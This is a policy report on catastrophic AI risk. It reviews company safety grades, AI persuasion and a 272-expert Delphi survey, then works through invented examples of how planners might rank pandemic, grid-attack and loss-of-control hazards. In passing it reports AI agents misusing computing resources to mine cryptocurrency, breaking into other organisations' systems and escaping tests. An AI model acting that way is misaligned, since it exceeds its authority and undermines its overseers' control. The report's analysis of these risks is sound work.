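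Comparisons suggest that AI companies' safety practices differ widely. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and the three Chinese companies it assessed received a D or lower. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive developer could score badly. In the summer of 2026, after the index came out, models from the two top-rated companies broke into other organisations' systems. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that a company's controls will work.

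Companies rarely publish their safety budgets, so reliable figures on spending are scarce. In 2024 Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety accounted for about 2% of published AI research, but this counts papers instead of money and leaves out companies' unpublished work. Promises of resources are not always reliable either. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team responsible had never received that much.

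Anthropic's recent reorganisation is a more concrete sign of investment. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It also says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses, which suggests that the effort is serious and that there was a lot to fix. The company has recruited thousands of people, so these moves probably involve only a small share of its staff.

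Companies have a financial reason to spend too little on safety research. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million in expected harm, of which the company would suffer $5 million. The company would lose $5 million by funding the project, although society as a whole would gain $90 million. Governments can fund such projects, and they can ask companies for safety budget and staffing figures as a condition of large contracts.

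### Would people follow advice in a crisis?

The harm from any of these failures also depends on how well society copes. CNAS includes social resilience among the conditions that shape catastrophic risk, and AI could weaken it by making false messages cheaper to produce and more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a study in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

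Even a modest effect could matter in an epidemic. In the earlier example, precautions cut the number of people each patient infects from two to 0.8. Suppose this requires 90% of people to follow them. If false messages lowered that share to 70%, and the benefit fell in proportion, each patient would infect about 1.07 others, and the outbreak would grow instead of dying out. The same drop in compliance might make little difference in another emergency, so the danger is greatest where a response depends on nearly everyone taking part.

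But this example assumes that an attacker can reach millions of people and change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics, and people who fear for their families may listen more to a doctor or a neighbour than to a chatbot. In no well-documented case has AI persuasion changed the outcome of a major emergency. AI could also help the authorities, for example by answering questions in many languages when phone lines are full.

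Fake warnings may be easier to spread than new beliefs. A convincing imitation of an official's voice could send people towards danger, and after a few fakes they might ignore a real order to evacuate. Agencies can prepare by choosing in advance which channels they will use, telling the public how to check a message, and practising with local doctors and broadcasters. These measures cost little and also help against ordinary rumours.

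### Is China the most likely origin?

CNAS argued in 2024 that AI catastrophes were especially likely to originate in China because of the Communist Party's push to speed up AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of information about accidents. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) makes a similar argument by comparison with the 1986 disaster at the Soviet nuclear power station in Chernobyl. While the superpowers worried about nuclear war, a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and a bungled official response caused that catastrophe.

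The concern about censorship is well founded. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. But China does regulate AI. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. Since November 2025, operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. However, the rules on AI services are largely about political content, and the government may not share incident reports with the public or other countries.

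Chinese safety work has also grown. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by an Alibaba team, disclosed that an AI agent had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency during training, without instructions to do so. Chinese developers have therefore reported such behaviour at least once, but one report does not show that they do so reliably.

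The best-known incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke out of tests began at two American companies and a British government institute. This counts against the claim, but less than it may seem to. If organisations in one country disclosed 80% of their incidents and those in another only 20%, equal numbers of incidents would look like a four-to-one difference. Chinese companies may have had similar accidents that nobody outside knows about. But a foreign victim could expose a serious intrusion, as Hugging Face did.

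The American lead in capability is a stronger reason to doubt CNAS's claim. New dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, and American companies have those models and far more computing power to run them. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, which could partly offset this difference. On present evidence, the first accident of a new kind is more likely to begin in the United States, though an accident in China may be more likely to stay hidden until it is harder to contain.

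Inspections at home therefore deserve at least as much attention from American planners as intelligence on China. An accident that starts in either country could spread to the other, and the two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Its value will depend on whether officials use it early, before they know whose model caused the incident. Joint exercises with simulated incidents would be an inexpensive way to test whether they would do so.

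## Which AI risks do experts rank highest?

Governments have to set priorities before anyone can measure most AI risks directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. One way to cope is to ask experts for their judgement. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years highest for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, at about 21% each. These figures are easy to misread, partly because the panel counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

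### How the panel worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. They then see how the others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the rest by reputation, and the exchange of reasons shows when experts disagree only because they read a definition differently. An early RAND study asked experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their answers moved closer together over the rounds, but this did not show that they were right.

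The AI panel answered in September, October and November 2025. Its members came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. They considered 24 risks, which earlier researchers had distilled from more than 1,700. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to how likely they thought each level was in the period to 2030. For example, 15 points on "catastrophic" meant a 15% chance of catastrophic harm.

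They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address AI risks.

| Risk | Experts who claimed relevant knowledge | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
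| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Without mitigation, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%. With mitigation, five stayed above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

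### Ties at the top

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity of harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all score 3.49, power centralisation scores 3.47, and false information scores 3.44. These scores differ by at most 0.05, which is far too little to rank the five risks against each other.

Mean severity also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" can mean a thousand times as many deaths. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm has a mean of 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of level 1 and level 5, but only the second could cause a catastrophe. The percentages for catastrophic harm are therefore more useful to planners who care about catastrophes. False information is in the top five by mean severity and misalignment is not, but misalignment has the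 higher percentage, at 17% compared with 12.8%.

The percentages don't give an exact order either, because their intervals overlap. The intervals show only how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not how wrong the experts might be.

The experts also disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes, which the averages don't show. An average of 20% could mean that everybody said 20%, or that four-fifths said 5% and the rest said 80%. On misalignment, one expert thought that by 2030 models might complete 40-to-80-hour engineering tasks on their own, which would allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another doubted that any AI tool could yet form its own goals. Both wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, and the panel might answer differently now.

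### Does mitigation work better on some risks?

The risks that fell most between the two scenarios, by eight to ten percentage points, had started high. Saeri and colleagues warn that their design cannot distinguish between three explanations for this, so the falls don't show that these risks are the most tractable. The experts may have thought that cheap measures work especially well on these risks, they may have known of measures already under way, or the risks may have fallen more because they were higher to begin with. If mitigation halved every risk, one at 20% would drop by ten points and one at 6% by three.

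Comparing proportional falls removes most of this last effect. Competitive dynamics then falls the most, by nearly 60%, compared with 39–47% for the other risks in the table. But the scenario itself may explain this. Experts had to imagine companies and governments making sensible efforts on safety, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not. Accepting the premise therefore meant assuming that part of the competition problem was already solved.

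The scenario also did not specify the measures, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary tests and another a new regulator. The researchers did not ask what any measure would cost or how well it would work. The answers therefore cannot show how much risk a given budget would remove, which a planner needs to know to judge tractability.

### Why the percentages do not add up

The 18 risks that scored at least 10% add up to at least 180%. That total is the expected number of categories in which a catastrophe occurs (at least 1.8), not a probability, and one event can belong to several categories.

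Two of the study's categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from what AI can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use by people. A pathogen that someone designed with AI would fit under both. If every catastrophe involving weapons or cyberattacks also counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the two categories would be 21.5%. It would be 38% if the two were independent and 42.5% if they never coincided. The researchers did not ask the panel about such combinations, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) repeats their warning against a single overall figure.

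Competitive dynamics overlaps with almost every other risk because it causes other risks. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a rushed release led to a biological attack, the same deaths could count under competition, capabilities and weapons.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

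The study's catastrophic level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When US agencies assess new rules, they value each prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million. Even at $10 million each, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

Experts were instructed to use the highest level that any one type of harm reached, according to the survey instructions that MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, published with its data. The 2021 power failure in Texas would fall in or near the catastrophic level because of its cost, although its death toll was thousands of times too low to qualify on its own. Experts could also choose that level without any deaths or financial losses, for instance for a worldwide loss of privacy or a collapse of public trust in facts.

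The question asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", so an expert could reasonably add up smaller losses rather than consider only single events. One panellist wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI decisions under $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. That comes to $100 billion over five years, which would count as a "catastrophe" even if there were never an emergency to respond to.

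After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" losses from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks do more than $10 billion of damage every year. But "severe" losses end at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no level to put it in.

For a planner mainly concerned with mass deaths, the percentages are upper limits. The panel's chance of a million deaths from weapons and cyberattacks is at most 21%, and it may be much lower if many experts were thinking of cyberattacks that cause large financial losses. The study groups biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons in one category, so its results don't help in choosing between DNA screening and repair crews for power companies.

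It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. Slattery (2026) summarised the study in an online forum post, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If not, he suggested, people might be associating AI with risks that it had not increased. This objection is fair for cybercrime and inequality, which already do enormous damage without AI, but weaker for misalignment, which requires an AI system.

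### Who answered, and how the form shaped the answers

The researchers invited 826 experts through two trackable channels, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. About four-fifths of the panel came from North America and Europe. Only 12 members worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies, so few are likely to have seen classified intelligence or unreleased models.

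Different groups also rated different risks. With mitigation, environmental harm and dangerous capabilities share the highest figure, 12%, but only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. If some groups of specialists exaggerate their own subject more than others do, the ranking partly reflects who rated each risk.

The form may also have raised the figures. People who divide probability among a set of options tend towards equal shares, a bias that Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described in 2005. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20%, close to the panel's highest averages. The averages differed between risks and fell with mitigation, so the experts were not necessarily guessing, but the possible bias makes it much less striking that every risk stayed above 5%. A form with more levels at the low end might well have produced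 lower estimates for catastrophe. From the second round on, experts also saw charts of their colleagues' answers, which could have pulled them towards an early average, accurate or not.

Saeri and colleagues present the 10% line only as a reference point and acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. Neil Thompson, a co-author, goes further in MIT Sloan's announcement, saying that risks at that level would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is weak because engineers in those industries can draw on records of component failures and accidents, while the panel's percentages are averages of opinion.

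The panel's top concerns provide a partial check, because every expert saw all 24 risks for this question. When asked to choose the three that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power centralisation, and 22.1% chose disinformation and influence. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each received 21.6%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks received about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the panel did not choose them.

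Competitive dynamics tied for first in severity but is not among these top five concerns, perhaps because people asked what worries them name an outcome more readily than its cause. Overreliance on AI ranks higher as a concern (eighth) than for severity (20th). Its low severity ranking is not good evidence that overreliance would be safe in a missile-warning centre, because the study's description of the risk focuses on emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and its example of a critical situation is a medical emergency.

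### Why forecasters give much lower figures

In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which people competed to forecast existential risks accurately. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which range from 0.01% to 0.35%. But a catastrophe in the tournament meant about 800 million deaths, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold, and unlike in the Delphi study, a financial loss alone did not qualify.

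The different thresholds might explain much of the gap. If each tenfold increase in deaths made an event four times less likely, a threshold 800 times as high (2.9 tenfold steps) would lower the probability by a factor of 4^2.9, or about 56. The panel's 21.5% would then become about 0.4%, close to the top of the tournament's range. Reaching the bottom of the range would take a factor of about 14 per step instead of four. The factor of four is made up, but the example shows that people with similar beliefs could give very different numbers.

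Experts and forecasters also disagree when asked the same question. In the tournament, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe of that size by 2100 at 12%, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 2.1%. That record is a good reason to listen to superforecasters, but it comes from questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting global catastrophes.

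Other predictions about AI have been wrong in both directions. Experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how well AI-assisted novices would do in the Massachusetts laboratory trial, while AISI underestimated the models that solved its hardest cyber range. A planner therefore can't correct expert estimates by dividing them all by the same number, because experts don't always exaggerate.

Saeri and colleagues also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is limited support, since estimates of 2% and 20% would agree by that standard. The threshold in the platform question they cite is also different yet again, at 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

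### Do experts think governments are ready?

In August 2025 the charity Good Ancestors published the Australian AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey that asked whether the government's existing measures were adequate. According to Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, 64 experts with backgrounds in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law assessed five threats. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that between 78% and 93% called current measures inadequate, depending on the threat.

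Loss of control had the highest share. The share was 86% for the misuse of open-weight models and 80% for agents that exceed their authority, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release about the survey.

The experts also estimated the chance that each threat would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, meaning more than nine deaths or A$20 million in costs. They put this chance at 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control. These figures are compatible with the Delphi panel's because the threshold for harm here is much lower. If loss of control occurred, the typical expert expected more than 1,000 deaths or more than A$20 billion in costs, the survey's highest level of harm.

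The Strategist claims too much when it concludes that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The top consequence level has no upper limit, so an accident that killed 2,000 people would get the same rating as a pandemic that killed millions. Evidence from outside the survey is also thinner than the experts' ratings might suggest. In October 2026, the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found only weak plausibility for most of the components of loss of control. It still recommends monitoring them as models become more autonomous, which is sensible because the danger could be large even though the evidence for it is weak.

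The experts' judgment of government measures deserves more weight than their probability estimates, since existing laws and agencies are easier to assess than the chance of a catastrophe. That judgment has its own biases, though, because Good Ancestors, which ran one of the surveys, campaigns for an AI safety institute and an AI act in Australia. The two surveys are also not fully independent, since Greg Sadler, who led the Good Ancestors survey, is one of the Delphi study's many co-authors. Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, after the experts had answered.

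### What a planner can take from the rankings

The rankings are most useful as a check on a department's own list. If experts put a risk's chance of causing a catastrophe above 15% and no agency has a plan for it, someone should be able to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as that the risk consists mostly of financial losses that another ministry handles. Some researchers would rank power centralisation first, but it is the risk most likely to be left off the list, because few security agencies treat it as their job.

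The Delphi panel agreed more about who is exposed than about how likely a catastrophe is. It placed national security among the three most vulnerable of 14 sectors, along with information and finance. It rated national security most vulnerable to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks. The survey defined the sector as the armed forces, so these ratings do not cover civilian intelligence agencies. The experts gave governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models the main responsibility for reducing most risks, but a judgment about who ought to act depends on values as well as evidence.

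A government could commission a more useful survey for much less than the cost of a laboratory trial. It should cover deaths and financial losses separately, with several thresholds for each, and treat biological weapons and cyberattacks as separate risks. The same people should rate every risk, and some of them should have security clearances. They should estimate the chance of each harm without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a specific measure whose price is stated, such as compulsory DNA screening. The survey should also include questions that can be settled within a year, such as whether an AI-assisted attack will shut down a hospital network for a week. After a few rounds, officials would know whose estimates to trust more, at least for events frequent enough to test them.

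## How can hazards be ranked by magnitude, tractability and novelty?

Experts' rankings show which risks worry them most, but a budget also depends on what the money would achieve. The same billion dollars could pay for disease surveillance, repair crews for power companies or inspectors at AI companies. To compare these uses, a planner can ask how much harm each hazard would do (its magnitude), how much a given effort would reduce the risk (its tractability), and to what extent the hazard lacks precedents, data and an institution prepared to handle it (its novelty).

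A planner can rank hazards by calculating directly with magnitude, tractability and probability. Novelty doesn't enter the calculation directly, because a hazard does no extra harm by being new. It matters mainly because a new hazard's probability is harder to estimate and early work on it may achieve more.

### From criteria to numbers

Counting deaths is the simplest way to measure magnitude, but it leaves out most of the harm from a long blackout or a payment failure. Planners can include economic damage by converting it into an equivalent number of deaths. At $10 million per prevented death, roughly the value US agencies use, $100 billion in damage counts as 10,000 deaths. Planners who dislike that conversion can rank hazards separately by deaths and by economic damage.

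A hazard's magnitude should be the average harm across its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If an engineered pathogen would kill 1 million people in nine outbreaks out of ten and 41 million in the tenth, its average magnitude is 5 million deaths. Using the worst case for the pathogen and a typical case for a cyberattack would bias the comparison.

Tractability depends on the intervention as well as the hazard. Calling pandemics tractable means little without specifying a programme, its cost and a date by which it would work. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes one way to quantify tractability. The group, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, estimates what percentage of a problem would disappear if the resources devoted to it doubled. Doubling might remove 10–100% of the damage where progress is easy, and only 1% where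 it is slow. A budget office needs a slightly different figure, the share of the risk that a given sum would remove.

Without probability, these two criteria give absurd results. A large enough asteroid could kill more people than any pathogen, so it would lead the list if anyone had a halfway workable plan to deflect it, however rarely such asteroids arrive. The full formula is:

value per unit of cost = probability × loss × share of risk removed / cost

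If the probability is yearly, the loss is measured in deaths and the cost is in billions of dollars, the result is the expected deaths averted each year per billion dollars. The probability and the loss should cover the whole hazard, including the risk that exists without AI. Disease surveillance, for example, also detects natural outbreaks, so a planner who counted only AI-assisted ones would undervalue it.

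### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that each measure stays effective for the same number of years and that its benefit is proportional to the money spent on it.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Deaths if it occurs | Share of risk removed | Cost | Expected deaths averted a year per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.2% | 5 million | 10% | $2 billion | 500 |
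| Attack on the power grid | 5% | 2,000 | 40% | $1 billion | 40 |
| Loss of control of AI | 0.01% to 1% | 10 million | 5% | $1 billion | 50 to 5,000 |

The pandemic has a 0.2% chance each year of killing 5 million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths a year. The programme prevents a tenth of these, or 1,000, for $2 billion, so it prevents 500 deaths per billion dollars. The grid attack is much more likely and much easier to prevent, but it comes last because it kills far fewer people. It would stay behind the pandemic even if its probability were 50% instead of 5%, so there is little point in refining that estimate before ranking the attack.

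The grid programme may still be worth funding. At $10 million a death, averting 40 deaths a year is worth $400 million a year, so the programme would pay for itself in two and a half years. If the attack also did $100 billion of economic damage, the programme's value would rise from the equivalent of 40 deaths averted a year to 240. Adding $10 trillion to a pandemic's losses would raise the pandemic figure only from 500 to 600. A low rank means that other uses of the money do more good, and a planner with enough money should fund everything whose benefits exceed its cost.

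Loss of control could rank first or nearly last, depending on its estimated yearly probability. At 0.1% it ties with the pandemic, and at anything higher it ranks above it. Two officials who agree on everything else in the table could therefore disagree about which of the two hazards ranks higher because one estimates 0.05% and the other 0.2%, and they could not settle the disagreement from records of past events.

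Real programmes seldom have linear returns, and diminishing returns often favour splitting a budget, even when the planner is sure which hazard is worst. Suppose the first billion dollars spent on pandemics removed 8% of the risk, averting 800 deaths a year, and the second removed only 2%, averting 200. If loss of control had a probability of 0.1%, so that a billion spent on it would avert an expected 500 deaths a year, the best plan for $2 billion would be to spend one billion on each.

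### What is better information worth?

Suppose the planner has $1 billion and thinks that 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the true probability of loss of control. Spending the money on that hazard would avert 50 deaths a year if the lower figure is right and 5,000 if the higher one is, an average of 2,525. The pandemic programme would avert 500, so the planner should spend the money on loss of control.

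Suppose a study could reveal the true figure before the planner spends anything. If it were 1%, the planner would still choose loss of control and avert 5,000 deaths. If it were 0.01%, the planner would switch to the pandemic and avert 500 instead of 50. The study would raise the average from 2,525 to 2,750, averting 225 more expected deaths a year. The planner could spend up to about $82 million of the billion on it and still expect to avert more deaths than without it.

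That assumes the study is always right. If it were right only 80% of the time, a finding of 0.01% would leave a 20% chance that the true figure was 1%. Loss of control would still have an expected value of 1,040, more than the pandemic, so the planner would prioritize loss of control whatever the study found, and the study would have no value. In this example, a study has to be right more than about 91% of the time to change the decision. Most individual studies of AI risk probably fall short of that accuracy, but several weaker studies might reach it together if they agree and have different flaws.

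If the study delayed spending by a year and the measure still had to end on the same date, the planner would also lose a year of benefits. The perfect study would then be worth waiting for only if the measure could otherwise have run for more than about 12 years. The planner could avoid part of this loss by starting the measure while funding the study, as long as the money could still be redirected later.

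The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet from the federation's work with the Future of Life Institute, applies this reasoning to policy proposals. It advises officials to ask anyone proposing a policy what evidence would change their mind about a risk, and whether that evidence will arrive before the chance to act has passed. It also recommends tracking a few indicators, such as how long AI systems can work on their own, and tying them to decisions. In the worked example, officials might agree in advance to move money from pandemics to loss of control once their estimate of that risk passed 0.1%. This would save time, but only if tests gave enough warning.

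### How causes combine

A ranking of hazards can miss measures that reduce several of them a little. Independent inspection of AI companies might reveal both that a model can help create a pathogen and that it tends to act without authorization. Suppose a $1 billion measure of this kind cut the pandemic risk by 3%, the grid risk by 10% and the loss-of-control risk by 2%.

| Hazard | Expected deaths a year | Reduction | Deaths averted a year |
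|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| Attack on the power grid | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Loss of control, at 0.1% a year | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Total | 20,100 | | 510 |

The shared measure's total of 510 is about the same as that of the best measure against a single hazard. A planner who looked at one hazard at a time would have rejected it, because it is far from the best measure against any of the three. If the probability of loss of control is 0.01%, its total falls to 330 and it ranks second to the pandemic programme. If the probability is 1%, its total rises to 2,310 and it ranks second to the loss-of-control measure. Ranking second in both cases makes the shared measure attractive when nobody knows which probability is right.

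However, small reductions in risk are hard to estimate. If inspection cut the pandemic risk by 1% instead of 3%, the total would drop from 510 to 310. A DNA supplier can test whether its screening catches a dangerous order, but no comparable test shows how much a better safety culture reduces the chance of a pandemic. A planner should therefore be wary of any measure that ranks first only because its supporters estimate that it has a small effect on many large hazards.

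Analysts can make such estimates less arbitrary through pathway modelling, which traces how a cause would lead to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses flowcharts that run from an AI capability to an event and then to its consequences. In its biological scenario, a developer releases a design tool, and a malicious user obtains it, then designs, produces and releases a biological agent. Officials can act early, by limiting what the tool can do, or later, by containing the outbreak.

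Some pathways offer fewer places to act. For a sudden loss of control to a superintelligent system, the paper's measures mainly apply early in the pathway, such as halting development as AI research approaches dangerous levels of automation. For a gradual loss of control, in which AI takes over so much work that people can no longer support themselves, the paper describes early action as difficult because society wants the capabilities that cause the problem. Most measures then have to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. The paper assigns no probabilities or severities, so planners can use its flowcharts to find measures but not to choose between them.

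The federation's division of risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence comes closer to the formula. Its booklet defines the three parts as follows:

- Threat: who might act, why, and with what abilities
- Vulnerability: where a system could fail or someone could misuse it
- Consequence: what would follow, including how far the harm would spread and how long it would last

Threat and vulnerability together determine the probability, and consequence is the loss. The 5% chance of a successful grid attack, for example, could be a 10% chance that a capable group tries multiplied by a 50% chance that it succeeds. The planner could avert 40 deaths a year by deterring two-fifths of the attempts, blocking two-fifths of those that would have succeeded, or preventing two-fifths of the deaths, and can choose whichever is cheapest.

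Because risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, a cause that increases all three raises risk by more than the sum of the separate increases. Competition between developers, for example, might give attackers better tools, lead utilities to install AI controls they have barely tested, and leave staff too short of practice to run the plant by hand. If each part rose by 20%, the risk would rise by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Likewise, cutting each part by 20% would remove nearly half the risk. Multiplication also means that the benefits of separate measures can't be added together. If one measure removes 40% of a risk and another removes 50%, and they work independently, together they remove 70%, not 90%. A planner who added up the benefits claimed by different agencies could count more than 100% of a risk as removed.

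### Does a new hazard deserve extra weight?

People who call a hazard novel may mean that its probability is very uncertain, that no institution has prepared for it, or that early work would achieve a lot. Each of these can justify spending, and the calculation already accounts for each. Wide uncertainty makes information more valuable. An unprepared institution will respond badly, which raises the expected loss. When early work achieves a lot, the same money removes a larger share of the risk.

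Adding a bonus for novelty would count these effects twice. If a planner doubled the score for loss of control because it is new, it would rank above the pandemic once its probability passed 0.05%, instead of 0.1%. If the true probability were 0.06%, the planner would fund work on loss of control and avert 300 deaths a year, when the same money spent on the pandemic could have averted 500.

Novelty also differs from neglectedness, which concerns how much others already spend on a problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three terms:

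- Scale: the good done by solving a given share of the problem
- Solvability: the share solved by a given percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar or person represents

The percentages cancel out, leaving the good done per extra dollar or person. An extra $10 million is a 10% increase for a problem that already receives $100 million but only a 0.1% increase for one that receives $10 billion. According to the article, a looser version of the method, scoring each factor by feel, can lead to double counting. A planner who has estimated how much risk the next billion dollars would remove has already accounted for existing spending and should not add points for neglect.

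New hazards are not always more neglected than familiar ones. For decades, small water companies have needed staff who can run their plants by hand, and many still lack them. AI-assisted biology is much newer, yet Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab has already attracted large public and private commitments. Neglectedness also depends on how narrowly a problem is defined. Almost nobody spends money specifically on defending one particular county's water supply against AI-assisted attacks, but national cybersecurity spending protects that county too.

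There is still a serious argument for looking at novel hazards first. *Hazards with escalation potential*, a study published by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, drew on specialists' judgements to identify which of 302 recognised hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, and found only ten. The study treats AI separately, as a process that could create new hazards or make others worse. It argues that risk assessments favour the most likely and frequent events, while institutions prepare for events of known frequency and manageable severity. A department that ranked hazards by its own records would score anything that had never happened as zero. Early action can also be cheap. A regulator can require a manual override in the design before utilities connect AI to their controls, but adding one to thousands of finished plants would cost far more.

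But novelty also attracts attention for reasons that have little to do with harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. Governments can make similar mistakes. Before Hurricane Katrina, critics complained that the new Department of Homeland Security had diverted staff and money from storm preparation to counterterrorism. Governments seldom create a new task force for ordinary influenza, old dams or winter blackouts, although planners have good data on these hazards and know which measures work.

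The first million dollars spent on a new hazard might pay for an obvious fix, or it might go to people who do not yet know what to study. Novelty is therefore a good reason to fund a plan, an exercise and some research soon, since these cost little and will show whether larger spending makes sense. A familiar hazard with a proven remedy should not lose the largest share of the budget just because another hazard is newer.

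### Where simple rankings go wrong

Instead of multiplying numerical estimates of probability and harm, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid in which they rate each as low, medium or high. A matrix is quick to use and lets people without data take part, but it can put hazards in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might give one point for a yearly probability of up to 1%, two for 1–10% and three for anything higher. For harm, it might give one point for fewer than 1,000 deaths, two for up to 100,000 and three for more. The planner then multiplies the two scores.

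| Hazard | Probability points | Harm points | Score | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| Attack on the power grid | 2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Loss of control at 0.01% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Loss of control at 1% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 100,000 |

The matrix ranks the grid attack first although it has the fewest expected deaths, and it doesn't show a hundredfold difference in the probability of loss of control. These errors are common. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. He also found that matrices can do worse than a random ranking when more harmful hazards are less likely, according to Eight to Late (2009), a personal blog. Catastrophic risks usually fit that description. A matrix can still help people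 list hazards and notice gaps, but the planner should set the order with rough numbers, even if those numbers are accurate only to a factor of ten.

Rough numbers can also mislead when a hazard has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as their size grows. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed how lack of data can cause fat tails. Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If a statistician knows its average and spread exactly, the chance that it lands more than five standard deviations on the bad side is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the statistician knows the average but has to estimate the spread from four observations, the chance that it lands more than five estimated standard deviations on the bad side is about 1 in 270. The statistician has far less reason to rule out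 an extreme in the second case, even though the world might be no more dangerous.

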